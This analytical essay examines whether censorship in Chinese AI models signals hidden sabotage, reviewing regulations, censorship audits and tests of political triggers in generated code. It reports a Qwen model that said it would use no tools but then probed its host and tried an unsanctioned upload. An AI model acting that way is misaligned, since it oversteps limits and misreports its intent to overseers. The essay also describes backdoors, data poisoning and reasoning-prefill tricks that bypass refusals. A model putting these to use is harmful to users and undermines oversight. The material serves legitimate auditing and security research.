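# Whether Censorship in Chinese AI Models Is Evidence of Hidden Sabotage

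## Censorship, backdoors and training side effects

Chinese AI models avoid or slant certain political subjects, and published Chinese rules require much of this. A user who asks one what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 may get a refusal. The user then at least knows that an answer is missing and can look elsewhere.

Flawed software is harder to notice than censorship. In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported on Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after asking it to write apps for different clients. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reported that the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app when the prompt named a US defense contractor than when it named a Chinese one. Engineers at the American firm would see only their own app and have nothing to compare it with. Hirundo has a commercial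 interest in the result, since it offers an altered copy of the model that it says closes the gap. But other companies have reported similar results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes weaker code from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 when the prompt included politically sensitive words, and Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code Technical Appendix* reports weaker code from three of four Chinese models when the user appeared to work for the US government.

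A developer that censors on its government's behalf might also sabotage on its behalf, so the refusals could be a warning about the code. Judging that inference requires understanding what censorship and sabotage each involve, and how little people can learn from a downloaded model about how it was made.

### What a downloaded model contains

Most of the models in question are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. These parameters are numbers, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 as having 671 billion of them.

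Training sets those numbers in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The model picks up grammar, facts and programming habits, both good and bad. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or scores its answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. A model learns to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them, mostly at this stage. Developers who want a model to work as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands on a computer, also train it on many practice tasks during post-training.

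A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a service's operator places before each user's request, such as to answer briefly or avoid certain topics. It is not part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model can write a new one. Refusals that come from the developer's system prompt or website filter therefore disappear when someone else runs the model, but refusals that come from training remain in the downloaded weights, as would any sabotage that came from training.

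Having a model's weights is not enough to know what the developer trained it to do. An auditor who suspects a hidden condition in ordinary software can search the source code for the line that skips a password check for certain clients. A model has no such line, because training spreads each behavior over a vast number of weights, and nobody can reliably identify the behavior from the weights, let alone the reason for it. Auditors can run the model many times, but only on inputs that somebody thought to try. The training data and training code would help much more, but Meinhardt and colleagues call that degree of openness uncommon. An open-weight model is still easier to examine than one that a company keeps on its own servers, because testers can run it in private, as often as their budget allows, and can alter the weights to see what changes.

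### Three questions

It helps to sort the behaviors by whether the developer intended them, whether the developer concealed them, and whether they damage the task the user set.

*Overt censorship* means refusals, omissions and slanted answers on political subjects. Published rules require it, and users can see it by asking ordinary questions. A *planted backdoor* is harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be any feature of the input, such as a word, a date or the identity of a client. A *training side effect*, also called an artifact, is unintended behavior that results from training on something else.

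| Behavior | Intended? | Concealed? | Harms the user's task? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt censorship | Yes | No: the rules are public and the refusals are visible | Where the task touches a restricted subject | A chatbot declines to discuss Tiananmen in 1989 |
| Planted backdoor | Yes | Yes, until the trigger appears | Yes, once the trigger appears | Invented case: a coding model leaves a hole in the login page whenever the prompt names one particular ministry |
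| Training side effect | No | No, though it can go unnoticed for a long time | Sometimes | A model tries to save a file to a server that featured in its practice tasks |

The censorship is overt in its rule and in the refusals that users see, but not in its method. Developers seldom publish which subjects they listed, which examples they used or how they scored the answers. They could keep a method for sabotage secret in the same way. But developers outside China rarely publish their full training methods either, so this secrecy is weak evidence about any one developer.

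Running the model can show whether it does harm, but not whether anyone intended the harm. Testers can count how many apps have security holes and for which clients, but a backdoor and a training side effect can produce the same results. Hirundo's 19 percent, taken at face value, would fit in either row of the table. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Booz Allen acknowledged the same limit and did not claim to have shown deliberate insertion.

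In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, was running a security evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. Cohere had asked the model for a rule to detect malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it listed what was on its host computer and tried to send a small test file to Alibaba cloud storage in Beijing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The file contained short placeholder text, and the attempt failed.

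The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports outside researchers' more mundane explanation for the episode, which looked like espionage because of the server's location. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice setups. If those setups routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model would learn to save files there by default. Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up test, which steered the model toward the behavior and so did not measure how often it occurs unaided. Cohere supplied the start of a network command, and the model completed it with web addresses, some of them for Alibaba servers in China. Cohere answered that the original attempt had happened without any such help, put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000, and released the raw records. One researcher who examined the records concluded that the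 model can invent suspicious addresses and found no evidence there of a deliberate backdoor.

Cohere said that it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate, and that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could. The innocent explanation still looks more likely, because a spying operation would gain little from placeholder text sent on a tiny fraction of calls during a task that involved no secrets. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang also said that the company had seen inventive attempts to escape sandboxes in the records of its own models. Even if the behavior is accidental, it could still harm a firm by sending its real files to the wrong server.

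### Cases that fit the scheme badly

Suppose a student asks a model to summarize the 2019 Hong Kong protests and receives a fluent answer that gives the government's account and omits the protesters' demands. The developer intended the slant, and a published rule may well require it, but the student can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. This harms the student, because the summary they asked for is misleading. The policy still counts as overt censorship, even if the reader doesn't notice its effect. It needs no secret trigger, and anyone can expose it by asking an ordinary question and checking the answer against another source.

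Ordinary bad code can also be mistaken for sabotage. Veracode, a software security company, had 18 models write code in four programming languages and checked it for four common kinds of flaw. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, the overall vulnerability rate was 38 percent, down from 44 percent in the previous round. The two best performers, both American, failed on more than one task in four. These flaws appear without a trigger, so they supply the *baseline rate*, which is how often a behavior occurs when the suspected trigger is absent. With a baseline that high, a flaw in one program from a Chinese model is almost no evidence of sabotage. Suspicion is justified only if the rate rises when a particular client or subject appears in the prompt, and even that rise could be a side effect of training.

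Weak defenses against manipulation don't by themselves show sabotage either. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests that found Chinese models far easier than American ones to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) and to hijack. Buyers should care about this weakness because attackers can exploit it. But a developer who put less effort into safety training would produce the same result, and the weakness is present for every user.

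A third party can also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. In a technique known as data poisoning, an outsider publishes doctored text or code online, expecting a developer to collect it as training data. The resulting backdoor is deliberate, hidden and harmful when triggered, but the developer is one of the victims. An investigator who found such a trigger in a Qwen model would know that the model was dangerous but would still have to find out who planted the backdoor.

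Outsiders can also plant backdoors after release, since anyone can modify an open-weight model and upload the result. One route is a LoRA, a small file of add-on weights that adjusts a larger model's behavior. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRAs before a company uses them. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for sharing open models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family in March. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's count had reached 151,448 by August. A backdoor in one of those derivatives would not by itself implicate Alibaba.

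### Use outside China

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. Some of those downloads presumably came from within China, because Hugging Face finds that models tend to get the most use in the region where they originate. Lambert and Brand, who counted only about 1,500 language models, put cumulative downloads of Chinese models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. A year earlier, American models had led by 177 million to 97 million.

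Downloads are a rough guide to use. Automated software pipelines inflate the totals by fetching the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one to the count. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Large companies have been slower to adopt open-weight models. Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that these models were still far from the norm in business use that month, though many executives were trying them out.

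Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text, according to a congressional report that Uren cites. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and inventory. Chinese models have also been used in national projects outside the US. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The article also reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen.

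Two US House committees opened an investigation into the matter in April 2026. In October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with other firms' products developed using DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released their joint report on November 20. The committees pointed out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

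Some commentators question whether a model's origin is the right concern. The China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued, as Semafor reported, that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Her argument addresses the fear that a Chinese company will collect users' data, but it does little to address the fear of a backdoor, which would be in the weights on any server. Uren found the committees' account of the risks vague, since problems that are hard to detect could exist in any AI system, wherever it was made. He has a point, but Chinese developers, unlike most others, work under published rules on the political content of their models' output.

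## What Chinese rules require and how much the models censor

Two public documents, a 2023 regulation and a technical standard, set out most of what Chinese developers must keep out of their models' answers. The standard turns the regulation into test questions and pass rates.

### The 2023 regulation

Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of national virtues. It prohibits content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also prohibits content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and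 harmful information".

Some of those prohibitions would be ordinary in other countries, but the ban on harming the nation's image would be unusual. It is vague enough to cover a truthful account of a massacre. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations, so a cautious developer has reason to train its model to avoid more than the rules clearly forbid.

Article 4 also requires providers to take measures against discrimination, including by nationality and region, and to work to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A coding service that gave American clients weaker software would be hard to reconcile with either requirement.

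Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. The rules therefore do not require a bank in Ohio that runs Qwen on its own servers to censor anything. The bank's copy may still be censored, because a developer that trains one model for both its Chinese service and download releases the domestic restrictions with the weights.

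The regulation also pushes developers to change the model itself. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem through measures such as further training. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

### The filing test

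Developers prepare their filings using the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, although the website Tech Jacks Solutions notes that such standards become obligations in practice once regulators cite them in enforcement.

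The standard lists 31 risks. The first group, on socialist values, closely follows the prohibitions in Article 4. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. An appendix describes how to test for these risks.

| Part of the assessment | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
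| Test questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | 90 percent of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95 percent of the sample refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At most 5 percent of the sample refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 sampled items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked automatically | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |

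Providers can use keywords to screen training data and to detect forbidden input from users. They must also reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. This rule could exclude a news site that often criticizes Beijing. The resulting model might not need to refuse questions about what the site reported, because it would never have learned that information.

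The standard applies the 90 percent mark to what the model outputs directly, before any other processing, so placing a filter over an uncensored model would not be enough to pass. Blanket refusal would also fail, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer can satisfy both requirements by training the model to give approved answers.

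Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies release new models so quickly. The pass marks therefore describe what developers are supposed to do, and the models themselves still have to be tested.

The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to remove any they find, by retraining or other means. Assessors check for records of this work. Neither document orders developers to harm foreign users, and no public Chinese rule that does so has come to light. This is weak evidence against sabotage, because a government that wanted it would be unlikely to publish the order. Still, the public rules document a cause for the censorship but not for the suspected sabotage.

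### Censorship in the weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran DeepSeek-R1's weights themselves to avoid the developer's website and filters. They started with 1,965 articles, archived by the independent media organization China Digital Times, that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They used these to draw up 96 sensitive categories and collected questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and the American model GPT-4o.

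They then removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. This was necessary because many prompts about China ask for something harmful that merely happens to involve the country, which is why OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored around 83 percent of an older collection of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party. Finally, they put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 it censored.

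R1's censorship rate on the final set is therefore 100 percent by construction. A second test, in which the researchers had another model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, gives a better idea of frequency. The rate was above 90 percent in 86 categories, including 66 in which R1 censored all 30 questions. It fell to 67 percent for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialization campaign that ended in famine. All of these subjects were chosen for their sensitivity, so the figures don't measure how often a typical user would encounter censorship.

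R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. It skipped this step in the 10,030 censored responses, 97.3 percent of which gave a stock statement favorable to Beijing. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. The other 2.7 percent were plain refusals. This mix would suit a filing test that penalizes both forbidden content and excessive refusal. R1 came out before the current standard took effect, but the standard builds on a technical document from February 2024.

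The same questions produced very different results in other languages and other models.

| Model | Language of the prompts | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 100 percent, by construction |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 99.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Korean | 81.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Farsi | 61.2 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4 percent |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | English | 0.15 to 0.30 percent |
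| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | English | 0.13 percent (13 clear refusals) |

The English row can't be compared with the other languages, because the researchers chose prompts that were censored in English. The gap between Chinese and Farsi is more informative, and Naseh and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much attention each language received in the censorship training. The differences between models are larger. DeepSeek and Alibaba work under the same national rules, and DeepSeek-V3 contributed to R1's training, yet V3 and QwQ-32B answered most of the prompts that R1 would not. The rules therefore explain why Chinese developers censor, but not how much censorship a particular model's weights contain.

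Censorship also depended on the form of the request. The researchers saw none when they asked R1 to summarize or translate the archived articles rather than answer questions about the same subjects.

Naseh and colleagues also wrote the opening words of R1's reasoning ("Okay, the user is asking") and let the model continue, repeating the phrase when the first attempt failed. R1 then gave full answers to 97.86 percent of the prompts it had censored. Its developers had evidently left the information in the weights and trained the model not to give it.

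Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used a similar trick to find subjects that an auditor might not think to test. Their program starts the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model complete the list. It then writes ordinary requests about each new item, without the starting phrase, to check whether the model refuses them. Confirmed items become starting points for the next round. The researchers first tried the method on Tulu-3-8B, an American model whose safety training data are public, and recovered about 30 of the 36 topics it had been trained to refuse.

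They then examined DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. Asking this model directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal the political ones, but the crawler found refusals on topics including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama itself showed no comparable pattern.

Rager and colleagues called the empty reasoning in the refusals "thought suppression". In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, 96 percent of the refusals had empty reasoning. But 40 percent of the responses with empty reasoning were not refusals. They were either short answers to harmless questions or longer answers that followed the Party's position. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore a common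 sign of political censorship in this model, but it rarely causes a refusal by itself.

The two audits reached different results for the 70-billion-parameter model. Naseh and colleagues found censorship on only 0.15 percent of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found a broad pattern of political refusals. They used different questions and different ways of deciding that a topic was forbidden, which could explain some of the difference, but neither paper resolves it. A buyer should be wary of any single censorship rate for a model, especially one from a test with unusual prompts.

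### Filters on the hosted service

A Chinese model may censor more on its developer's website than when people run it themselves. The clearest case is QwQ-32B, which refused almost nothing when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, but was much stricter in Alibaba's web version. Outsiders can't inspect the censorship added on the website, but they can detect it by comparing the two versions.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's API, which lets other programs send requests to the company's servers. They took 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue. Only 12 topics produced no answer. For four of them, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which comes from the service rather than the model's weights. For the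 other eight, it returned a blank.

Far more often, R1 answered a different question from the one it was asked. In 72 cases, about 11 percent of the total, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. This happened most with legal institutions, politics and historical events, and never with technology or rural issues.

None of the 20 comparison topics, which included the death of Queen Elizabeth II and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, produced such a switch. But 20 is a small sample. Even if the true rate for these topics were also 11 percent, a sample of that size would contain no cases about one time in ten. A broader measure, the share of key words from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, was lower for the sensitive topics by a statistically significant margin.

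Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the answers that R1 would have given without suppression. They fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's. V3 used words such as "objective" and "transparency" in many answers where R1 did not, while R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are frequent in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. This part of the evidence is weaker because V3 has its own style and its own censorship, and "innovation" is also common in corporate writing.

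Naseh and colleagues found far more censorship than this, and the way each team counted may explain the difference. R1's stock statement about Taiwan mentions Taiwan several times, so it would pass the keyword test of Qiu and colleagues, while Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. The teams also selected their prompts differently, since only Naseh and colleagues discarded the questions that R1 answered. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier team got its high rates from distilled models with stricter moderation. This is less likely, because the high rates came from the full R1 and the distilled models censored almost nothing in that audit.

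### Omissions and false statements

Both audits found that the models also censor in ways that are harder for users to see than refusals. A comparison of nine models, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, measured both kinds of censorship on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the questions and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an article from CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia. When the Chinese models did answer, their responses were much shorter and less reliable. They disputed the premise, left out key information or invented facts.

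UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian analysis in which DeepSeek answered a question about the Bucha atrocities in Ukraine with a vague reference to international concern. It then added, unasked, that China had always supported peace and dialogue. Few users would think of a massacre by Russian forces as a Chinese political topic. CEIAS also cites research that found Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's responses outside political contexts.

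This kind of slant seems harder to remove than refusals. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what it calls information guidance, meaning content shaped to steer public opinion. Adding a few words at the start of R1's reasoning got past its refusals, but a developer who gets an answer this way still has to check whether it is true and complete.

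Errors about China can also come from attempts to undo the censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found none of the usual censorship in it. But when two OpenAI models compared 600 of its answers with those the original R1 gave under the researchers' trick, one judged the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. These percentages are rough because models are imperfect judges. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. That error favors the Party's critics, so it can hardly be Party propaganda.

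### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese models for capability and security, and some for political content. According to NIST's summary of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, the company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS, and the pattern appeared in both English and Chinese.

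In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its original DeepSeek report, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. This time it reported a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Party talking points that a model goes along with when a question raises them. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

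An evaluator who tested Kimi only in English would think it fairly free of censorship, but a company that plans to serve Chinese-speaking customers would need to know that it is more censored in Chinese. Even the worst models went along with only about a quarter of the talking points, so "highly censored" does not mean that a model usually repeats them. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China in AI, and deciding which narratives are misleading involves judgment. But the academic audits, which built their own question sets, found similar results.

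CAISI also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

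GLM-5.2, a later model released in June 2026 by Z.ai, another Beijing company, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks ever succeeded against it. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, though less well than the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between products, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

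Z.ai works under the same content rules as DeepSeek, so those rules don't make poor resistance to hijacking inevitable. The difference between the two models seems to come more from how much effort each company put into security, or from how far the methods had advanced by 2026. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for censorship, so it can't show whether the safer model was also less censored.

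### Slant without an instruction

Kimi's results in Chinese and English could differ because Moonshot AI concentrated its censorship training on Chinese, or because the model's Chinese training text differs from its English training text. The Chinese web contains a great deal of state media and lacks many competing accounts because censors have deleted them. A model trained on it can therefore pick up the official version even if the developer adds no censorship of its own.

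A 2026 study in *Nature* supports this second route. It examined state media in training data and found Beijing-friendly answers in American models too. American developers are not required to uphold Core Socialist Values, so the text they collected explains the slant in their models better than any instruction to favor Beijing. The CAISI figures are consistent with this, since a model can repeat four times as many Party narratives as the American models only if those models repeat some.

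If a Chinese model gives Beijing's view of a border dispute when asked in Chinese, an American model may do the same. Before attributing the answer to political training, an auditor should ask both models the same question in the same language and measure how much their answers differ.

Refusals are stronger evidence of deliberate training. A model trained on state media would learn Beijing's position on Taiwan, but it would not obviously learn to apologize and decline to discuss the subject. The *PNAS Nexus* comparison found a gap of at least 27 percentage points in refusal rates between Chinese and Western models, which is hard to attribute to web data alone. R1 also tends to skip its reasoning and give a stock answer, which suggests that DeepSeek trained it on prepared responses.

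### Who ordered what

Even where training on censored answers is the likely cause of a model's refusals, the developer may not have intended all of them. A few censored examples can make a model censor many new questions. Naseh and colleagues added 30 examples in which R1 had censored a question about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, then trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on math and science tests were largely unaffected. With ten censored examples, the rate was 82 percent, or 98.5 percent if all ten used the same refusal.

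The effect also spread to subjects the researchers had not included. The model censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese topics, and it began answering some biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out its reasoning first. Those answers were not necessarily wrong, but a developer who wanted to restrict one subject could unknowingly change how the model behaves on others.

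Censorship can return even after someone has removed it. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1-1776 answered questions on all the Chinese political topics in their comparison. A compressed copy, with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, refused questions on ten groups of those topics. Companies routinely compress models to save money, and Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers. Nobody at Perplexity had wanted the refusals, and the company's tests had missed them because they covered only the uncompressed model. Perplexity fixed the problem in April 2025.

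Rager and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish an intended refusal from a training side effect without the training data. An outside auditor of DeepSeek or Qwen can work out which subjects the model avoids, how the language of the question changes the result, and whether the censorship comes from the weights or from a filter on the service, but can't see the instructions behind the censorship. Under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, providers must explain their training data and labeling rules to Chinese regulators on request, and the regulators must keep the commercial and state secrets they learn confidential. The developers and officials involved are therefore best placed to say who asked for a particular refusal, and the rules give outsiders no right to see their records.

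## Tests of whether political context makes code less secure

Censorship audits test how models answer questions about politics. Three companies have instead given Chinese models ordinary programming jobs and varied the description of the client. If a model left more security holes in a payment page for a bank in Tibet than in the same page for an unnamed bank, the difference would have to come from something the model learned in training, because the bank's location doesn't affect how the page should be written.

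CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo each reported that at least one Chinese model wrote less secure code when given political context. Their estimates of the effect vary widely, and two researchers tried to repeat CrowdStrike's result but could not.

### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive clients

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, published the first of these tests in November 2025. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography, and gave each one to DeepSeek-R1 under 121 system prompts. The plainest prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a client ("for a cybersecurity company"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan"), or both. R1 answered each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 replies, or 250 per system prompt. CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's service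 could have affected the code.

A second AI model graded every reply from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a CrowdStrike employee graded 85 replies by the same scheme, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink a measured difference between clients rather than create one. But a judge that could see the client's name might grade code for a controversial group more harshly, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the name.

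R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned no client or place. The rate was 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is closer to 43 percent, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. The company also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of northwestern China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it gives no rates for either.

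CrowdStrike gives two examples, which The Hacker News' *Chinese DeepSeek-R1 AI Generates Insecure Code When Prompts Mention Tibet or Uyghurs* (2025) describes in more detail. In one, CrowdStrike asked R1 to write a program to receive payment notifications from PayPal. When the prompt didn't mention a client, R1 produced secure code. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the program, handled user data unsafely and made errors that would have stopped the program from running. R1's response still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

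In the other, larger example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for an app where members of a local Uyghur community could register, sign in and find one another. The app worked, but it didn't check who was signed in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the members' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the versions, R1 also stored passwords with weak protection or none. The same request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

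These examples show how much damage a flaw could do, since a leaked list of Uyghur activists could put people in danger. They are weaker evidence of how often such flaws occur, because CrowdStrike built the Uyghur prompt from several triggers it had already identified and doesn't report how many fan club apps it generated or how it scored them.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association unintentionally affected the code it wrote, which would be an example of emergent misalignment. The company says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

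### How strong the Tibet result is

Two batches of 250 programs from the same model will seldom contain exactly the same number of flawed ones. To judge whether chance could explain a gap, statisticians divide it by the typical size of a chance gap. The result is called z. If a trigger had no effect, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time. For the control system in Tibet,

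z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.231 is the share of flawed programs in the two batches combined. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time.

That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested a single trigger, but it compared about 120 system prompts with the baseline. Even if none of them affected the code, about six would pass the 5 percent significance threshold by chance, roughly half of them as increases. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, z has to reach about 3.5. The Tibetan control system falls well short of that, and would have needed a rate of about 33 percent to reach it.

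This calculation assumes that the baseline came from one system prompt with 250 replies, that the replies were independent, and that CrowdStrike dropped no refusals from the count. A more precise baseline would help CrowdStrike's case, but even if the 19 percent had no error, z would be 3.3, which is still slightly too low. Assuming independence could make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is. Five answers to one task resemble each other, so the 250 replies contain less information about coding in general than replies to 250 different tasks would. But R1 received the same 50 tasks with and without the trigger, and a task-by-task comparison could detect a smaller effect than this calculation can.

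The effect of naming Tibet is also hard to isolate because the prompt names both a place and an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs factories and power plants, while the baseline names neither. R1 may write weaker code for industrial control systems wherever they are. If the rate were 23 percent for a prompt that named such a system but no location, for instance, Tibet would account for only about half of the increase. CrowdStrike's list of prompts includes one like this, but the company did not publish the result.

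The full data could give a much firmer answer than the one published comparison. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organizations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two lists. The total of 121 prompts fits a design that combined every general setting with every place or group and used each named organization on its own. If so, R1 wrote 3,000 programs for Tibetan clients of various kinds and 3,000 for matching clients with no place or group specified. With samples that large, a gap of four percentage points would be statistically significant even after the strict correction.

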